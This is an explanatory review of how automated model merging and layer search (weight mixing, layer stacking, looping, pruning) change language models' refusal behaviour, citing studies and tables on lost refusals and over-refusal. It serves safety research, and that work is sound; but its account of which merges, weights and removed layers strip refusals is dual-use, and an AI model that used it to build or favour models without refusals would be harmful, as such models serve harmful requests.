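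A benchmark score depends partly on luck, so a search that picks the highest scorer from many candidates will favor lucky ones. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true accuracy of 50%, and each answers 100 questions. Chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. If their errors are independent, the best score will be about 2.51 standard deviations above 50%, or 62.5%. The search appears to have gained 12.5 points, but that gain would disappear on new questions.

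In a real search, the errors aren't independent, because the candidates have the same parents and answer the same questions. A question that every candidate gets wrong lowers all their scores equally without changing their ranking. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this overlap for 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. That implies a correlation of about 0.6 between their errors.

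Only errors that candidates don't share can separate their scores, so a correlation of 0.6 multiplies the lucky gain by √(1 − 0.6), or 0.63. The best of the 100 equal candidates would then score about 58% rather than 62.5%. Merges of the same few parents are probably more alike than classifiers with different designs, which would shrink the gain further. Mania and colleagues also found high similarity among the models that two automatic searches produced on a smaller image dataset.

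In theory, luck can distort scores more when a search uses earlier scores to choose later models, as CMA-ES does. For k models chosen in advance and n test questions, the error from luck is at most on the order of √(log k / n). For a search guided by its scores, it can reach the order of √(k / n). For Akiba and colleagues' 1,000 trials on 1,069 questions, the first expression is about 0.08 and the second is nearly 1, too large to guarantee anything about accuracy. In practice, there has been less overfitting than this worst case allows. Researchers who built a new ImageNet test found little, even though models had been tuned on the old test for years, and Mania and colleagues set out to explain why. Akiba and colleagues also reported their final accuracy on separate questions, so lucky guesses during the search can't have inflated it.

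Luck in the score weakens the correlation between fitness and safety, because it is unrelated to refusals and doesn't push safety in either direction on average. In the invented example, suppose the candidates' true capability has a spread of 5 points and the test adds another 5 points of independent noise. The correlation then shrinks from −0.4 to about −0.28, and the expected fall in safety shrinks from 8 points to 5.7. The real gain in capability shrinks by the same factor, from 12.5 points to 8.9, but the winner's measured gain is nearly 18. A developer who weighs that score against the lost refusals will think the trade-off is better than it is.

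A short test can also mislead for reasons that have little to do with luck. Niloy (2026), in *Black-Box Optimization of Mixed Binary-Continuous Variables*, merged the Mistral-7B base model with an instruction-tuned version of it. The program randomly picked about half of the model's 291 groups of weights to mix and kept the base model's weights in the rest. CMA-ES then set how to mix the two parents in the chosen groups, using 15 generations of eight candidates and a proxy of about 100 maths questions.

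On a 97-question development set, the searched merge ranked first of nine models, ahead of its instruction-tuned parent and a plain average of its two parents. On the full GSM8K test of 1,319 questions, it ranked fourth with 28.6%, compared with 36.8% for the instruction-tuned parent and 34.6% for the plain average. Its rank on general knowledge also fell, from first on 100 questions to fourth on the full set of 14,042. Only the ranks are comparable between the short and full tests, because the same instruction-tuned parent scored 85.4% on the 97 questions and 36.8% on the full GSM8K test.

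Niloy attributes part of this to a proxy that didn't capture what the full tests require. That seems right, but the search did achieve something. Random mixing within the same kind of recipe scored 23.6% on the full maths test, 5 points below the searched merge, although that difference is uncertain because each had only three runs and the spread was wide. The lead over simpler methods did not carry over. A merge with half its groups stuck at the base model's weights had a serious handicap, which 97 fairly easy questions didn't reveal. Niloy did not test refusals. Because the base model is the parent without safety training, such a recipe could well have lost them, and the maths questions would not have shown that either.

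Automerger took selection on a public benchmark further, because its merges could enter the leaderboard and become parents of new merges. One of them, a SLERP merge of an earlier Automerger model and another top-ranked model, ranked first among 7B models for a week. In *AutoMerger created the best 7B model on the Open LLM Leaderboard*, Labonne reports that this model failed several maths and reasoning problems, did not stand out on AGIEval or another broad test, and sometimes filled its answers with stray formatting markers. He thought it might overfit the leaderboard, which Akiba and colleagues had predicted for this kind of repeated merging. But it beat all his previous models on EQ-Bench, a separate test, so its rank wasn't only due to overfitting. Labonne's post doesn't cover refusals.

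### Adding changes at more than full strength

Correlation and luck affect which candidate wins, but the limits set on the recipe determine which candidates a search can consider, and those limits are often wider than a person would choose. *Merge Large Language Models with mergekit*, a guide to merging by hand, recommends mixing weights that sum to between 0.9 and 1.1. The weights in Akiba and colleagues' winning recipe summed to nearly 2, and the team concluded that amplifying the parent models' contributions had worked better than interpolating between them.

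A simple model shows why this matters for safety. Let r₁ and r₂ be the push that each parent's task vector gives toward refusing harmful requests, with negative numbers for a push away from it. If the pushes add up, the merge gets

λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂

Suppose both parents have a push of −1. With weights of 0.5 each, the merge also has −1. With weights of 1 each, it has −2 and is less inclined to refuse than either parent. Both parents moved a little in the same direction and the recipe added the two moves, so this can happen without any conflict between the parents.

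Whether amplification helps or hurts safety depends largely on which model is subtracted to compute the task vectors. Akiba and colleagues subtracted a raw base model, so each parent's task vector included any refusals it had learned, and a larger weight would strengthen them. Hammoud and colleagues subtracted a safety-trained assistant, so a larger weight would increase each specialist's loss of refusals.

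Rough arithmetic suggests this could be enough to make a merge less safe than all its parents. WizardMath gave safe answers 11.6 points less often than Mistral, and MAmmoTH 26.6 points less often. If both losses applied in full, Mistral's 91.6% would fall to 53.4%, well below either specialist. The evolved merges gave safe answers 48% and 49% of the time. Safe-response rates don't really add up like this, and the winning recipes are unpublished, so the closeness may be a coincidence. The merges made by LM-Cocktail, whose weights had to sum to 1, lost less on the same data, as we would expect if this explanation were right.

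Developers sometimes go beyond the range between the parent models on purpose, and doing so is not inherently unsafe. Song and Zheng describe work in which researchers continue past an aligned model, in the direction alignment training had already moved it, and reach the desired safety properties sooner.

It isn't clear how much amplification improves capability. When Akiba and colleagues repeated their search with normalized weights, which rule out amplification, the merge scored 50.0% on Japanese maths instead of 52.0%. That is a difference of five answers on a 250-problem test, which could easily be due to chance. The average on general Japanese tasks fell further, from 70.5 to 65.9. These are single runs, but they suggest that most of the gain in maths did not depend on amplification.

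### How much the recipe matters compared with the parents

All of this assumes that candidates differ in safety. If every recipe for a given set of parents refuses equally often, σ_S is close to zero and selection can barely change safety. SkillSafe-Bench, which Ma and colleagues built for their 120 merges, shows how much the spread in safety varies. The table gives the attack success rate on fixed harmful prompts, in percent, averaged over the four merge methods. The "uncensored" model is a version of the assistant modified to stop refusing.

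| Assistant | Added model | Before merging | Weight 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths specialist | 20 | 17 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Uncensored | 20 | 26 | 33 | 47 | 58 | 61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths specialist | 17 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Uncensored | 17 | 19 | 24 | 30 | 39 | 54 |
| Mistral-7B | Maths specialist | 48 | 51 | 61 | 65 | 66 | 65 |
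| Mistral-7B | Uncensored | 48 | 51 | 57 | 60 | 62 | 64 |

For any one row and mixing weight, the attack success rate differed by at most 3.5 points across the four methods. The other choices mattered far more. At full weight on Qwen, adding the uncensored model instead of the maths specialist raised the rate by 50 points. With a maths specialist at weight 0.6, using Mistral instead of Llama raised it by 57 points.

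SkillSafe-Bench is good evidence that the merging method hardly matters when a single model is added to an assistant, but it doesn't show whether the method matters for the multi-parent merges that most searches build. Each of its merges adds only one model, so TIES has no conflicting changes to resolve and does little more than trim. Two of the four methods, a weighted average and plain addition of the task vector, should even produce the same model in this case. Their results still differ by up to 2.6 points, which suggests that much of the 3.5-point range is measurement noise. When Kozodoi and colleagues merged five specialists at once, the choice of method changed the refusal rate by 30 points.

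Nearly every search adjusts mixing weights, and their effect on safety varied widely between pairs of models. Across the five weights, the attack success rate has a standard deviation of about 14 points for Qwen with the uncensored model, 5 points for Mistral with the maths specialist, and less than 1 point for Llama with the maths specialist. With the invented correlation of −0.4 and 100 candidates, the formula would give expected losses roughly equal to these standard deviations. How much damage a search does could therefore depend heavily on which models it merges.

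The likely sign of the correlation also varies between pairs. If giving the maths specialist more weight improved maths ability, a search for maths ability would have reduced refusals on Mistral but not on Qwen.

Other merges into Qwen at weight 0.6 show how far an added model's own behaviour carries over. One model trained to stop refusing answered 63% of the harmful requests by itself, and its merge answered 47%; for a second, the figures were 68% and 62%. A third was advertised as a model without refusals, but it answered only 21%, about the same as Qwen, and merging it in did no harm. A model's name is evidently a poor guide to its effect, and a single run of a refusal test is more informative. The developer's intent is not a reliable guide either, since merging in a model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, with no aim of removing refusals, raised the rate from 20% to 28%.

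Gilestro found something similar for capability in lines of small language models that were merged repeatedly over six generations. In each generation, a model learned a new task and merged with a partner, using the mixing weight that scored best on held-out questions. Models that never merged reached about 80% accuracy, and those that always merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier reached 66%. Models that always merged with a contemporary from another line ended at 27%, so choosing the best mixing weight each time did not make up for an unsuitable partner.

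When the parent models are fixed, they largely determine the range of refusal behavior a search can produce. A developer could find out how wide that range is by testing refusals at a few mixing weights before the search begins. With several parents, the test would need to include weights that sum to more than 1 if the search may use them.

Programs that also choose the parent models, as Automerger and M2N2 do, have more influence over safety, and selecting for capability may do nothing to rule out unsafe merges. In SkillSafe-Bench, Qwen solved 80% of the GSM8K maths problems before merging. It still solved 80% after merging with the uncensored model at a weight of either 0.2 or 0.6, but it answered 26% of the harmful requests at 0.2 and 46% at 0.6.

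## Searches that choose and reorder layers

The searches described so far mix the parents' weights, so the merged model has as many layers as each parent. A layer search keeps the weights unchanged and chooses which layers run and in what order. It can delete a layer or run one twice, which mixing cannot do. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a refusal test of a model whose layers were chosen by a search for capability. The safety evidence comes from models that people pruned, looped or spliced by other means, so it applies to models built by layer search only by inference.

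A layer is one stage of a model's processing. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, and each layer reads the list and adds a correction to it. Because layers only add to the list, a model can skip a layer or run one from a sibling model, and the next layer still receives a list in the right format.

Hobbyists combined and reordered layers by hand before anyone automated the process. *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) describes Goliath-120b, a 2023 model that alternates overlapping blocks of about 16 layers from two fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 70B. The output of one model's 16th layer goes back into the other's layer 8, an arrangement that neither model was trained with. Ng did not find Goliath much better than the two models it was built from, but was astonished that it worked at all. Most such stacks perform badly, including the one that Akiba and colleagues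 built by hand.

### How the search works

Akiba and colleagues started with two parent models of 32 layers each. Choosing any of the 64 layers, or none, at each of 60 steps would allow 65⁶⁰ possible sequences, a number with 109 digits. Early trials also showed that some sequences with repeated or shuffled layers hurt performance. The team therefore restricted the search to sequences that mostly keep the layers in order.

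The search starts from a list of parent A's layers followed by parent B's, written out three times. Each of the resulting 192 slots has an on-off switch, and the merged model runs the layers whose switches are on, in order. If each parent had three layers, for example, a candidate might run A1, A2, B2 and B3 from the first copy of the list, then A2 and A3 from the second. The switches have 2¹⁹² possible settings, about 6 × 10⁵⁷, which is enormous but small enough for an evolutionary search to make progress.

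The search also evolves a scaling factor for every possible join between layers. In training, each layer adapts to the hidden states that its usual predecessor produces. An unfamiliar predecessor may produce numbers that are too large or too small, and even swapping two neighbouring layers lowers performance. If layer j follows layer i, the model multiplies the hidden state by W_ij before passing it to layer j. With 64 layers, W is a table of 4,096 numbers. The team fixed the factor at 1 wherever two consecutive layers of the same parent stay together, so that scaling could not improve a parent's own sequence.

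CMA-ES works with continuous numbers, so each switch is a number that counts as "on" when it is above zero. The switches for parent A's layers in the first copy start well above zero and all the others start at zero, so the initial distribution is centred on an unaltered parent A. A's first and last layers always begin and end the path, because the merged model uses A's tables for turning words into numbers and back. The search ran for 100 generations of 128 candidates, scoring them on batches of 200 Japanese maths questions. The team kept the version that did best on 200 further questions.

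When the team set every scaling factor in the best 7B stack to 1, performance fell by more than 20 percent. But scaling can only correct the size of the numbers in the hidden state. Akiba and colleagues report that the method fails if one parent had much longer fine-tuning than the other. They suspect that long training rearranges the hidden state, so that the same position represents different things in the two models.

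### What the searched stacks gained and lost

The team ran the search on 7B models and repeated it with two 13B models, ELYZA (Japanese) and MetaMath (maths). The table gives accuracy on Japanese maths, which the search used as its fitness score, and average performance on nine general Japanese tasks, which the search did not use. In the combined method, the team first mixed the models' weights and then ran a layer search on the merged model and the Japanese parent.

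| Model | 7B: maths | 7B: general Japanese | 13B: maths | 13B: general Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6 | 66.1 | 13.2 | 60.2 |
| Maths parent | 30.0 | 56.5 | 8.0 | 48.7 |
| Layer search, maths parent first | 36.4 | 53.2 | 23.2 | 46.6 |
| Layer search, Japanese parent first | not reported | not reported | 12.8 | 61.1 |
| Weight mixing | 52.0 | 70.5 | 31.2 | 59.7 |
| Weight mixing, then layer search | 55.2 | 66.2 | 34.0 | 60.4 |
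| Hand-built stack | 0.0 | 16.1 | not reported | not reported |

Layer search alone beat the better 7B parent by 6.4 points, far less than weight mixing did. Adding layer search to weight mixing gained another 3.2 points, or eight more correct answers out of 250, but lowered the general Japanese average by 4.3 points. At both sizes, the layer-searched stack that began with the maths parent was worse at general Japanese than either parent. These are single runs, but they measure searched stacks directly, and they show that an ability the search did not score fell below both parents while the one it scored improved.

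The order of the parents mattered a lot at 13B. With the Japanese parent first, the stacked model kept its general Japanese ability but gained nothing in maths. Akiba and colleagues' discussion swaps the two orders, but the path they published begins with the maths model, which agrees with their table.

The 13B path that began with MetaMath left out that model's layer 30. To find out why, Akiba and colleagues removed only layer 30 from the original MetaMath. Its score on Japanese maths rose from 8% to 10%. They conclude that layer search works partly by finding and removing layers that are redundant or harmful for the task.

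The gain is only five answers out of 250, so it may be chance. Still, layer 30 clearly wasn't needed for this benchmark, and a search that scores only this benchmark does not penalise removing it. The team did not report what else the layer did. MetaMath often failed these problems because it reasoned correctly but answered in English, so a layer that helped it write English could lower the score. The search could just as easily remove a layer that mattered for refusals but not for maths.

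### Repeating the layers of one model

A layer search can use a single parent model. In 2024 Ng reached first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard with a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B modified to run seven of its 80 layers twice. The model runs layers 0 to 51, jumps back to layer 45, and continues to the end. Every original layer still runs in its original order, and the weights don't change.

Ng chose the block by testing every possible one. An 80-layer model has 3,240 possible blocks, each defined by where it starts and ends, and Ng also tested the unmodified model. Running a full benchmark on each would have taken years, so Ng used two quick tests. One had 16 arithmetic questions, such as the cube root of a 14-digit number, which the model had to answer without writing out any steps, with partial credit for near misses. The other was EQ-Bench, where the model predicts how strongly a person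 in a described situation would feel various emotions. The search took days on two gaming graphics cards.

The chosen block improved scores on five of the six leaderboard benchmarks, none of which Ng had used in the search. The score on a test of multi-step reasoning rose from about 20.1 to 23.7, and the score on a hard maths test rose from about 36.0 to 39.0. IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit, fell from about 81.6 to 80.0. Ng, posting as dnhkng, announced the model in *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* and wrote that all the benchmarks had improved, but the results table in the longer post shows the drop. IFEval is the closest of the six to a test of trained-in behaviour. A fall of under two points is little evidence about refusals, but it shows that such behaviour can change even when other scores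 improve.

Ng's two tests also gave different results about which blocks were safe to repeat. Repeating almost any of the last 20 layers lowered the arithmetic scores, while repeating the final 10 had almost no effect on the emotion scores. A developer who ran only the emotion test would have thought the final 10 harmless to repeat. Ng also chatted with some of the altered models. The better ones seemed slightly sharper, while some of the bad ones fell into loops, and one wrote that it would act like a cowboy and then produced pages of laughter. These anecdotes suggest that re-layering can change a model's manner as well as its accuracy.

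Repeating a single layer almost never helped. Ng attributes this to multi-step circuits in the middle layers that work only as a unit. The scores fit this explanation, but the sweep doesn't test it directly. According to daily.dev's summary, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng trained a model in a follow-up to predict the scores of 2 million configurations, and single unbroken blocks from the middle of the stack still gave the best value. The method is still in use. XpressAI's *Qwen3.8-27B-RYS-GGUF*, published in August 2026, runs layers 16 to 19 of a much newer model twice, which XpressAI justifies with a small reasoning test.

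### A different path for each question

Ng and Akiba et al. looked for one path to use on every input. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, searched for a separate path for each question, which they call a program of layers. A program divides the model into short blocks and skips, keeps or repeats each one. They searched for programs using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds candidates one edit at a time and spends more trials on edits that have led to correct answers.

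On the easiest of five levels of maths questions, Qwen3-8B normally solved 42.3%. The search found a working program for 67.1% of the questions when it could skip layers, 70.3% when it could repeat them, and 92.4% when it could do both. These figures overstate what a user would gain, because the search checks each program against the correct answer and needs only one success. For 71.9% of the questions that the models already solved, a shorter program also gave the right answer, so the models did not need all their layers for those questions.

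Li and colleagues then trained a small router network to predict a good program from the question alone. On Llama-3.2-3B, it raised average accuracy from 32.8% to 35.1%. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, repeated the study on six models and confirmed most of the search results, but not the router's apparent ability to predict good programs. In their tests with the original setup, the router improved accuracy only by correcting the format of answers, and using a single program for all questions did this better. When they used a prompt that already corrected the format, the router's first choice was always the ordinary path.

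Akiba and colleagues saw a similar effect when layer search moved MetaMath's answers from English into Japanese. In both cases, changing the path improved the score partly by changing how the model presented an answer it could already nearly reach. Refusal also depends partly on how a reply begins, so such changes could plausibly affect it, though neither team tested this. Li and colleagues list safety among the things future work should evaluate before anyone uses the method in high-stakes settings.

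Westerhoff and colleagues also mapped which blocks of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers can be altered without harm. On knowledge questions, skipping or repeating a block that spanned layer 6 ruined accuracy, but skipping blocks after layer 25 reduced it only slightly. A capability search on this model could therefore change the late layers fairly freely, regardless of what else those layers do.

How redundant a layer looks also depends on the test. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared a test that copies one layer over another with a test that swaps two layers. On Qwen3-8B, using the swapping test to choose which layers to delete did several times less damage than using the copying test. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests did equally well. Garcia measured damage as worse prediction of ordinary text, which rarely calls for a refusal.

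### Refusals after layers are removed or repeated

Pruning studies provide the closest measurements of what deleting layers might do. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), researchers removed whole layers from small language models. The share of unsafe prompts refused fell in every model family, from a range of 66% to 97% before pruning to a range of 29% to 51% after. The researchers counted refusals by matching phrases, a method that agreed with a person's labels on 92% of 240 answers.

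Part of such a loss can be a drop in over-refusal, the refusal of harmless prompts. The unpruned Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. After pruning and a round of retraining without safety data, it refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. The gap between the two rates narrowed only from 46 to 44 percentage points, so the model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as before. It had become more willing to answer both kinds, including half of the unsafe prompts. Retraining with safety data restored both the refusals of unsafe prompts and the over-refusals.

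Looped models allow a cleaner test, because they run the same block of layers several times by design and a user can stop early. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) reports this test on Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. At half its usual depth, the model solved 69.2% of GSM8K maths problems, compared with 77.5% at full depth, but it lost its refusal behaviour. After a single loop, a classifier could still detect from the model's hidden state whether a request was harmful, scoring 0.967 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, against 0.986 at full depth. So the model still represented the harm, but it needed the missing loops to turn this into a refusal.

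This is the best evidence that a search for maths ability could remove refusals without the scores revealing it. A shortened model that kept 89% of its maths accuracy would look like a reasonable compromise. This conclusion is still an inference, because nobody searched for that path, and a model trained to loop may organize refusals differently from an ordinary one.

Adding loops can cause problems, and so can removing them. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (2026) reports that attack success and over-refusal vary with the number of loops. At two loops, three existing training methods produced models that refused unusually many harmless prompts. Both studies found that safety training across several depths helps. Ng's model had no such training for its repeated block, and neither did Akiba and colleagues' stacks.

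Removing parts of a model does not always make it less safe. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), researchers pruned weights with the goal of improving safety, and refusals on one set of harmful prompts rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. They removed individual weights rather than layers, so this is only a rough comparison with layer search. But the result suggests that the harm in the other studies comes from which parts people removed rather than from removal itself.

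### Which layers carry refusal

If refusal depended on a few identifiable layers, a developer could prevent the search from changing them. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for such layers by building hybrids of two models with the same architecture, only one of which was safety-trained. They copied chosen parts of the safety-trained model into the other model and counted refusals by reading every answer. These hybrids are the closest thing to a two-parent layer stack that anyone has tested for refusals, although they were built by hand and every layer stays in its usual position.

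The main pair of models was RealSafe-R1-7B and the DeepSeek model it came from, both with 28 layers. The larger of two experiments used 100 harmful prompts that RealSafe refused and the DeepSeek model answered, so the two models score 100 and 0 by construction. The table shows how many of these prompts the hybrids refused.

| Part copied from the safety-trained model | Refusals out of 100 |
|---|---|
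| First half of the layers | 24 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 |
| First, middle or last five layers | 8 each |
| Attention weights in every layer | 8 |
| MLP weights in every layer | 61 |
| MLP weights in layers 8 to 11 | 13 |

In each layer, attention moves information between words, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each word's numbers separately. Transferring the MLP weights carried over most of the refusals that could be transferred. Among blocks of four layers, layers 8 to 11 restored the most refusals, and they also ranked first in all six smaller searches on two pairs of models.

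Zong and colleagues' figures support the claim that some layers matter more to refusal than others, but not their stronger conclusion that refusal is localized, since the best block restored only 13 refusals out of 100. Their results for the two halves of the layers matter more for a layer search. In one pair of models, a hybrid that took either half from the safety-trained parent lost more than half of the refusals. The other pair, based on Llama-3.1-8B, depended much more on the first half, which restored 18 of 30 refusals on one set of prompts where the second half restored none. Each model would therefore need its own list of layers to protect.

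The team also found that adding safety-trained blocks sometimes lowered the number of refusals. When they added the MLP blocks one at a time, always choosing the block that helped most, refusals rose to 64 with six blocks and fell to 61 with all seven. This drop is weak evidence because the method leaves the block that seemed least useful until last, and a difference of three prompts is well within chance. A drop from 24 to 19 out of 30 in one smaller test is more suggestive, but choosing each block on the same prompts used for the final count favours combinations that did well by chance. If the effect is real, the number of layers a stack takes from its safer parent won't predict how often it refuses.

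*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) comes closest to an automatic search with a safety test. Its method selects modules from an English safety expert and adds them to models for less widely used languages. This improved safety without reducing general performance. But the method selects modules to transfer safety and doesn't reorder layers, so the results can't show how a search for maths ability would affect safety.

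Models that choose their own layer order provide more indirect evidence. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model with a router that picks the next layer as the model runs, using equal amounts of safe and unsafe web text and no labels. A simple classifier could tell safe passages from unsafe ones using only the router's choices, with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Harmful text therefore tends to take a different path through that model's layers. This shows that the order of layers can carry information about harm, although the team did not test refusals and ordinary models have only one path.

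The pruning results are most relevant to searches that can shorten a model, like those for programs of layers. They are less relevant to Akiba and colleagues' best 7B stack, which kept nearly every layer of its first parent and added more, and least relevant to Ng's, which repeated seven layers and removed none. Ng's model and the one it came from are both public, so running the same refusal test on each would show directly how repeating those layers affected refusals.

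## Adding a safety score to the search

None of the capability searches described so far included refusals in its fitness score. Hammoud and colleagues also ran a version that did, treating refusal as one more skill to optimize alongside biology or maths. Every merge they evolved this way gave safe answers more often than its capability-only counterpart. Under TIES, the safe-response rate rose from 61.6% to 78.1% for the Mistral pair and from 79.8% to 96.0% for the Llama pair, and accuracy rose slightly for both. The gains over grid search were usually smaller, from 0.1 to 8.4 points.

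### How the score works

The method needs a set of harmful questions paired with refusals. The team generated the questions with Dolphin-2.9-Llama3-8B, a public model without the usual refusals, because a safety-trained model might refuse to write them. They prompted it for one question at a time on 14 topics, including self-harm, privacy violations and financial crime, and deleted duplicates.

The team started from 1,000 harmful questions and paired them with the same 1,000 domain questions and answers that the capability-only search had used. Every parent answered every harmful question, and Llama Guard 2 labelled the answers. The team treated the answers labelled safe as refusals and kept one per question, chosen at random. If no parent gave a safe answer, they discarded the question.

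CMA-ES proposes recipes as before, but the program now scores each candidate merge on both sets. The merge still writes no answers of its own, and the program only checks how much probability it gives to each token of the recorded ones. The average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities is the cross-entropy. A merge that gives every token a probability of 60% has a cross-entropy of −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, and a merge that predicts every token with certainty has a cross-entropy of 0. The fitness combines the two sets:

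fitness = −(cross-entropy on refusals) − α · (cross-entropy on domain answers)

Hammoud and colleagues call this quantity a loss and write in their introduction that they minimize it, but each term in their equation is a negated cross-entropy. A better merge therefore has a higher value, so the search has to maximize it. Minimizing it would select the merge least likely to refuse.

The number α sets how much the domain answers count. Suppose candidate A has a cross-entropy of 0.4 on refusals and 0.9 on domain answers, while candidate B has 0.6 on both. With α = 0.3, the value the team used, A scores −0.67 and B scores −0.78, so A wins. With α = 1, A scores −1.3 and B scores −1.2, so B wins.

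### What the safety score gained

The table compares the safety-scored merges with those from the two earlier searches. All figures are percentages, and the accuracy tests are the same as before.

| Parents | Merge method | Safest parent | Safe responses, grid | Safe responses, capability-only | Safe responses, safety-scored | Accuracy, safety-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MAmmoTH | TIES | 91.5 | 72.7 | 61.6 | 78.1 | 54.2 |
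| Mistral, MAmmoTH | DARE-TIES | 91.5 | 72.9 | 60.6 | 78.3 | 54.0 |
| Mistral, MAmmoTH | SLERP | 91.5 | 75.1 | 71.9 | 77.6 | 54.0 |
| Llama, OpenBioLLM | TIES | 97.9 | 89.3 | 79.8 | 96.0 | 73.6 |
| Llama, OpenBioLLM | DARE-TIES | 97.9 | 89.3 | 80.1 | 96.1 | 73.8 |
| Llama, OpenBioLLM | SLERP | 97.9 | 82.3 | 86.0 | 90.7 | 74.2 |
| Mistral, MAmmoTH, WizardMath | TIES | 91.6 | 76.5 | 49.1 | 76.6 | 59.6 / 75.2 |
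| Mistral, MAmmoTH, WizardMath | DARE-TIES | 91.6 | 72.8 | 48.3 | 81.1 | 59.6 / 73.7 |

The Llama pair has the best results. Llama Guard 2 flagged about 350 of the 1,733 answers from the capability-only TIES merge and about 69 from the safety-scored one, compared with 36 from Llama itself. Both SLERP searches covered the same arc between the two models, and the safety-scored search found a merge that was 4.7 points safer than the capability-only one, with the same accuracy of 74.2%.

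On the Mistral pair, the safety-scored merges still gave unsafe answers more than twice as often as Mistral did. The three-parent merges also scored well below Mistral's 91.6% on safety, at 76.6% under TIES and 81.1% under DARE-TIES. They improved on the capability-only search by 27.5 and 32.8 points, but that search had done unusually badly. Compared with grid search, TIES gained 0.1 points (two answers out of 1,733) and DARE-TIES gained 8.3.

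Grid search is the more useful comparison for someone deciding whether to adopt the method, but it isn't quite fair either, because the team chose each grid merge for its accuracy alone. Choosing the best of the same grid merges using the new safety score would have shown how much of the gain requires an evolutionary search, but the team does not report doing this.

Accuracy didn't fall on the Mistral pair. Every safety-scored merge reached at least 54.0%, above MAmmoTH's 53.1%, which no capability-only merge had matched. Hammoud and colleagues suggest that the extra data kept the search from settling on a poor solution. That fits the earlier suspicion that the specialists' own answers had pulled the recipes too far toward the specialists. The refusals probably pulled them back toward the assistant, but this remains a guess without the winning recipes.

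### How sensitive the result is to the settings

Hammoud and colleagues varied the settings for one case, the Llama pair merged with TIES. Neither the safe-response rate nor accuracy changed much for α up to 0.5. At α = 1, which weights the two sets equally, the safe-response rate fell to 88.9%, about the same as with grid search, and accuracy was 73.4%, no better than the 73.6% at α = 0.3. Accuracy remained competitive even at α = 0, when the search scored only refusals.

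The formula for the correlated response shows why α can matter this much, because adding refusals to the fitness changes its correlation with safety. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the two terms vary equally and independently across candidates, and that their correlations with the safe-response rate are 0.7 for refusals and −0.4 for domain answers. The combined fitness then has a correlation with safety of

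(0.7 − 0.4α) / √(1 + α²)

This is 0.56 at α = 0.3 and 0.21 at α = 1. If safety has a spread of 8 points and the search picks the best of 100 candidates, the expected safety gain is 11 points at α = 0.3 and 4 points at α = 1, while a search on domain answers alone would lose 8. In this example, the larger safety gain at α = 0.3 would come with a smaller improvement in the domain score, 0.7 standard deviations compared with 1.8 at α = 1. The real merges show no such loss in accuracy, probably because this domain score was a poor guide to accuracy.

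The number of examples made little difference. With 200, 500 and 1,000 questions in each set, the safe-response rate was 95.6%, 93.0% and 96.0%, and accuracy stayed between 73.6% and 73.8%. The team concludes that safety depends more on the amount of data than accuracy does. But the safe-response rate was lowest with 500 questions, which looks more like variation between runs than an effect of sample size. If so, we should expect single runs to differ by about 3 points. These three runs are the closest the study comes to repeating a run.

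Longer searches gave slightly safer and less accurate merges, though not consistently:

| Result | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-response rate (%) | 95.7 | 96.0 | 97.3 | 96.3 |
| Accuracy (%) | 73.2 | 73.6 | 72.2 | 72.8 |

Hammoud and colleagues think refusals are harder to transfer and so need more steps. The evidence for this is weak, because each setting was run only once and going from 200 to 300 steps brought no further gain. The table does show that 50 steps were nearly enough. The team picked α = 0.3 and 100 steps after comparing results on this pair, so the pair's scores may be slightly too high. The Mistral results don't have this problem.

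The most informative variation repeated the earlier test with real domain questions and added refusals to real harmful prompts from the training portion of BeaverTails. The safety-scored merge reached 96.2%, against 89.7% for the capability-only one, both with 73.8% accuracy. Scoring refusals therefore added 6.5 points when the domain questions were good, compared with 16 points when they were poor. The real harmful prompts did no better than the synthetic ones, but both sets cover the same kinds of harm, because the 14 topics given to Dolphin are the 14 harm categories of BeaverTails. A test with other kinds of harm would better show how far the refusals generalize.

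### Weighting the parents by their loss

Hammoud and colleagues also added refusals to LM-Cocktail, the method that sets mixing weights without trying any merges. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) designed *LM-Cocktail* to repair models that fine-tuning had made worse at other tasks. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model to classify news articles, which raised its score on that task from 40.8% to 94.4% but lowered its average on 29 other tasks from 46.8% to 38.6%. Merging it with the original model and eight other specialists raised that average to 48.3% and left the news score at 94.4%.

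The method runs each parent on a few examples, and five were usually enough. It measures the parent's average cross-entropy L on the recorded answers and turns these losses into weights:

wₖ = exp(−Lₖ/τ) / [exp(−L₁/τ) + exp(−L₂/τ) + …]

The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights respond to differences in loss. Hammoud and colleagues' version omits τ, which is the same as setting it to 1. They pooled the refusals with the domain answers and applied the formula once.

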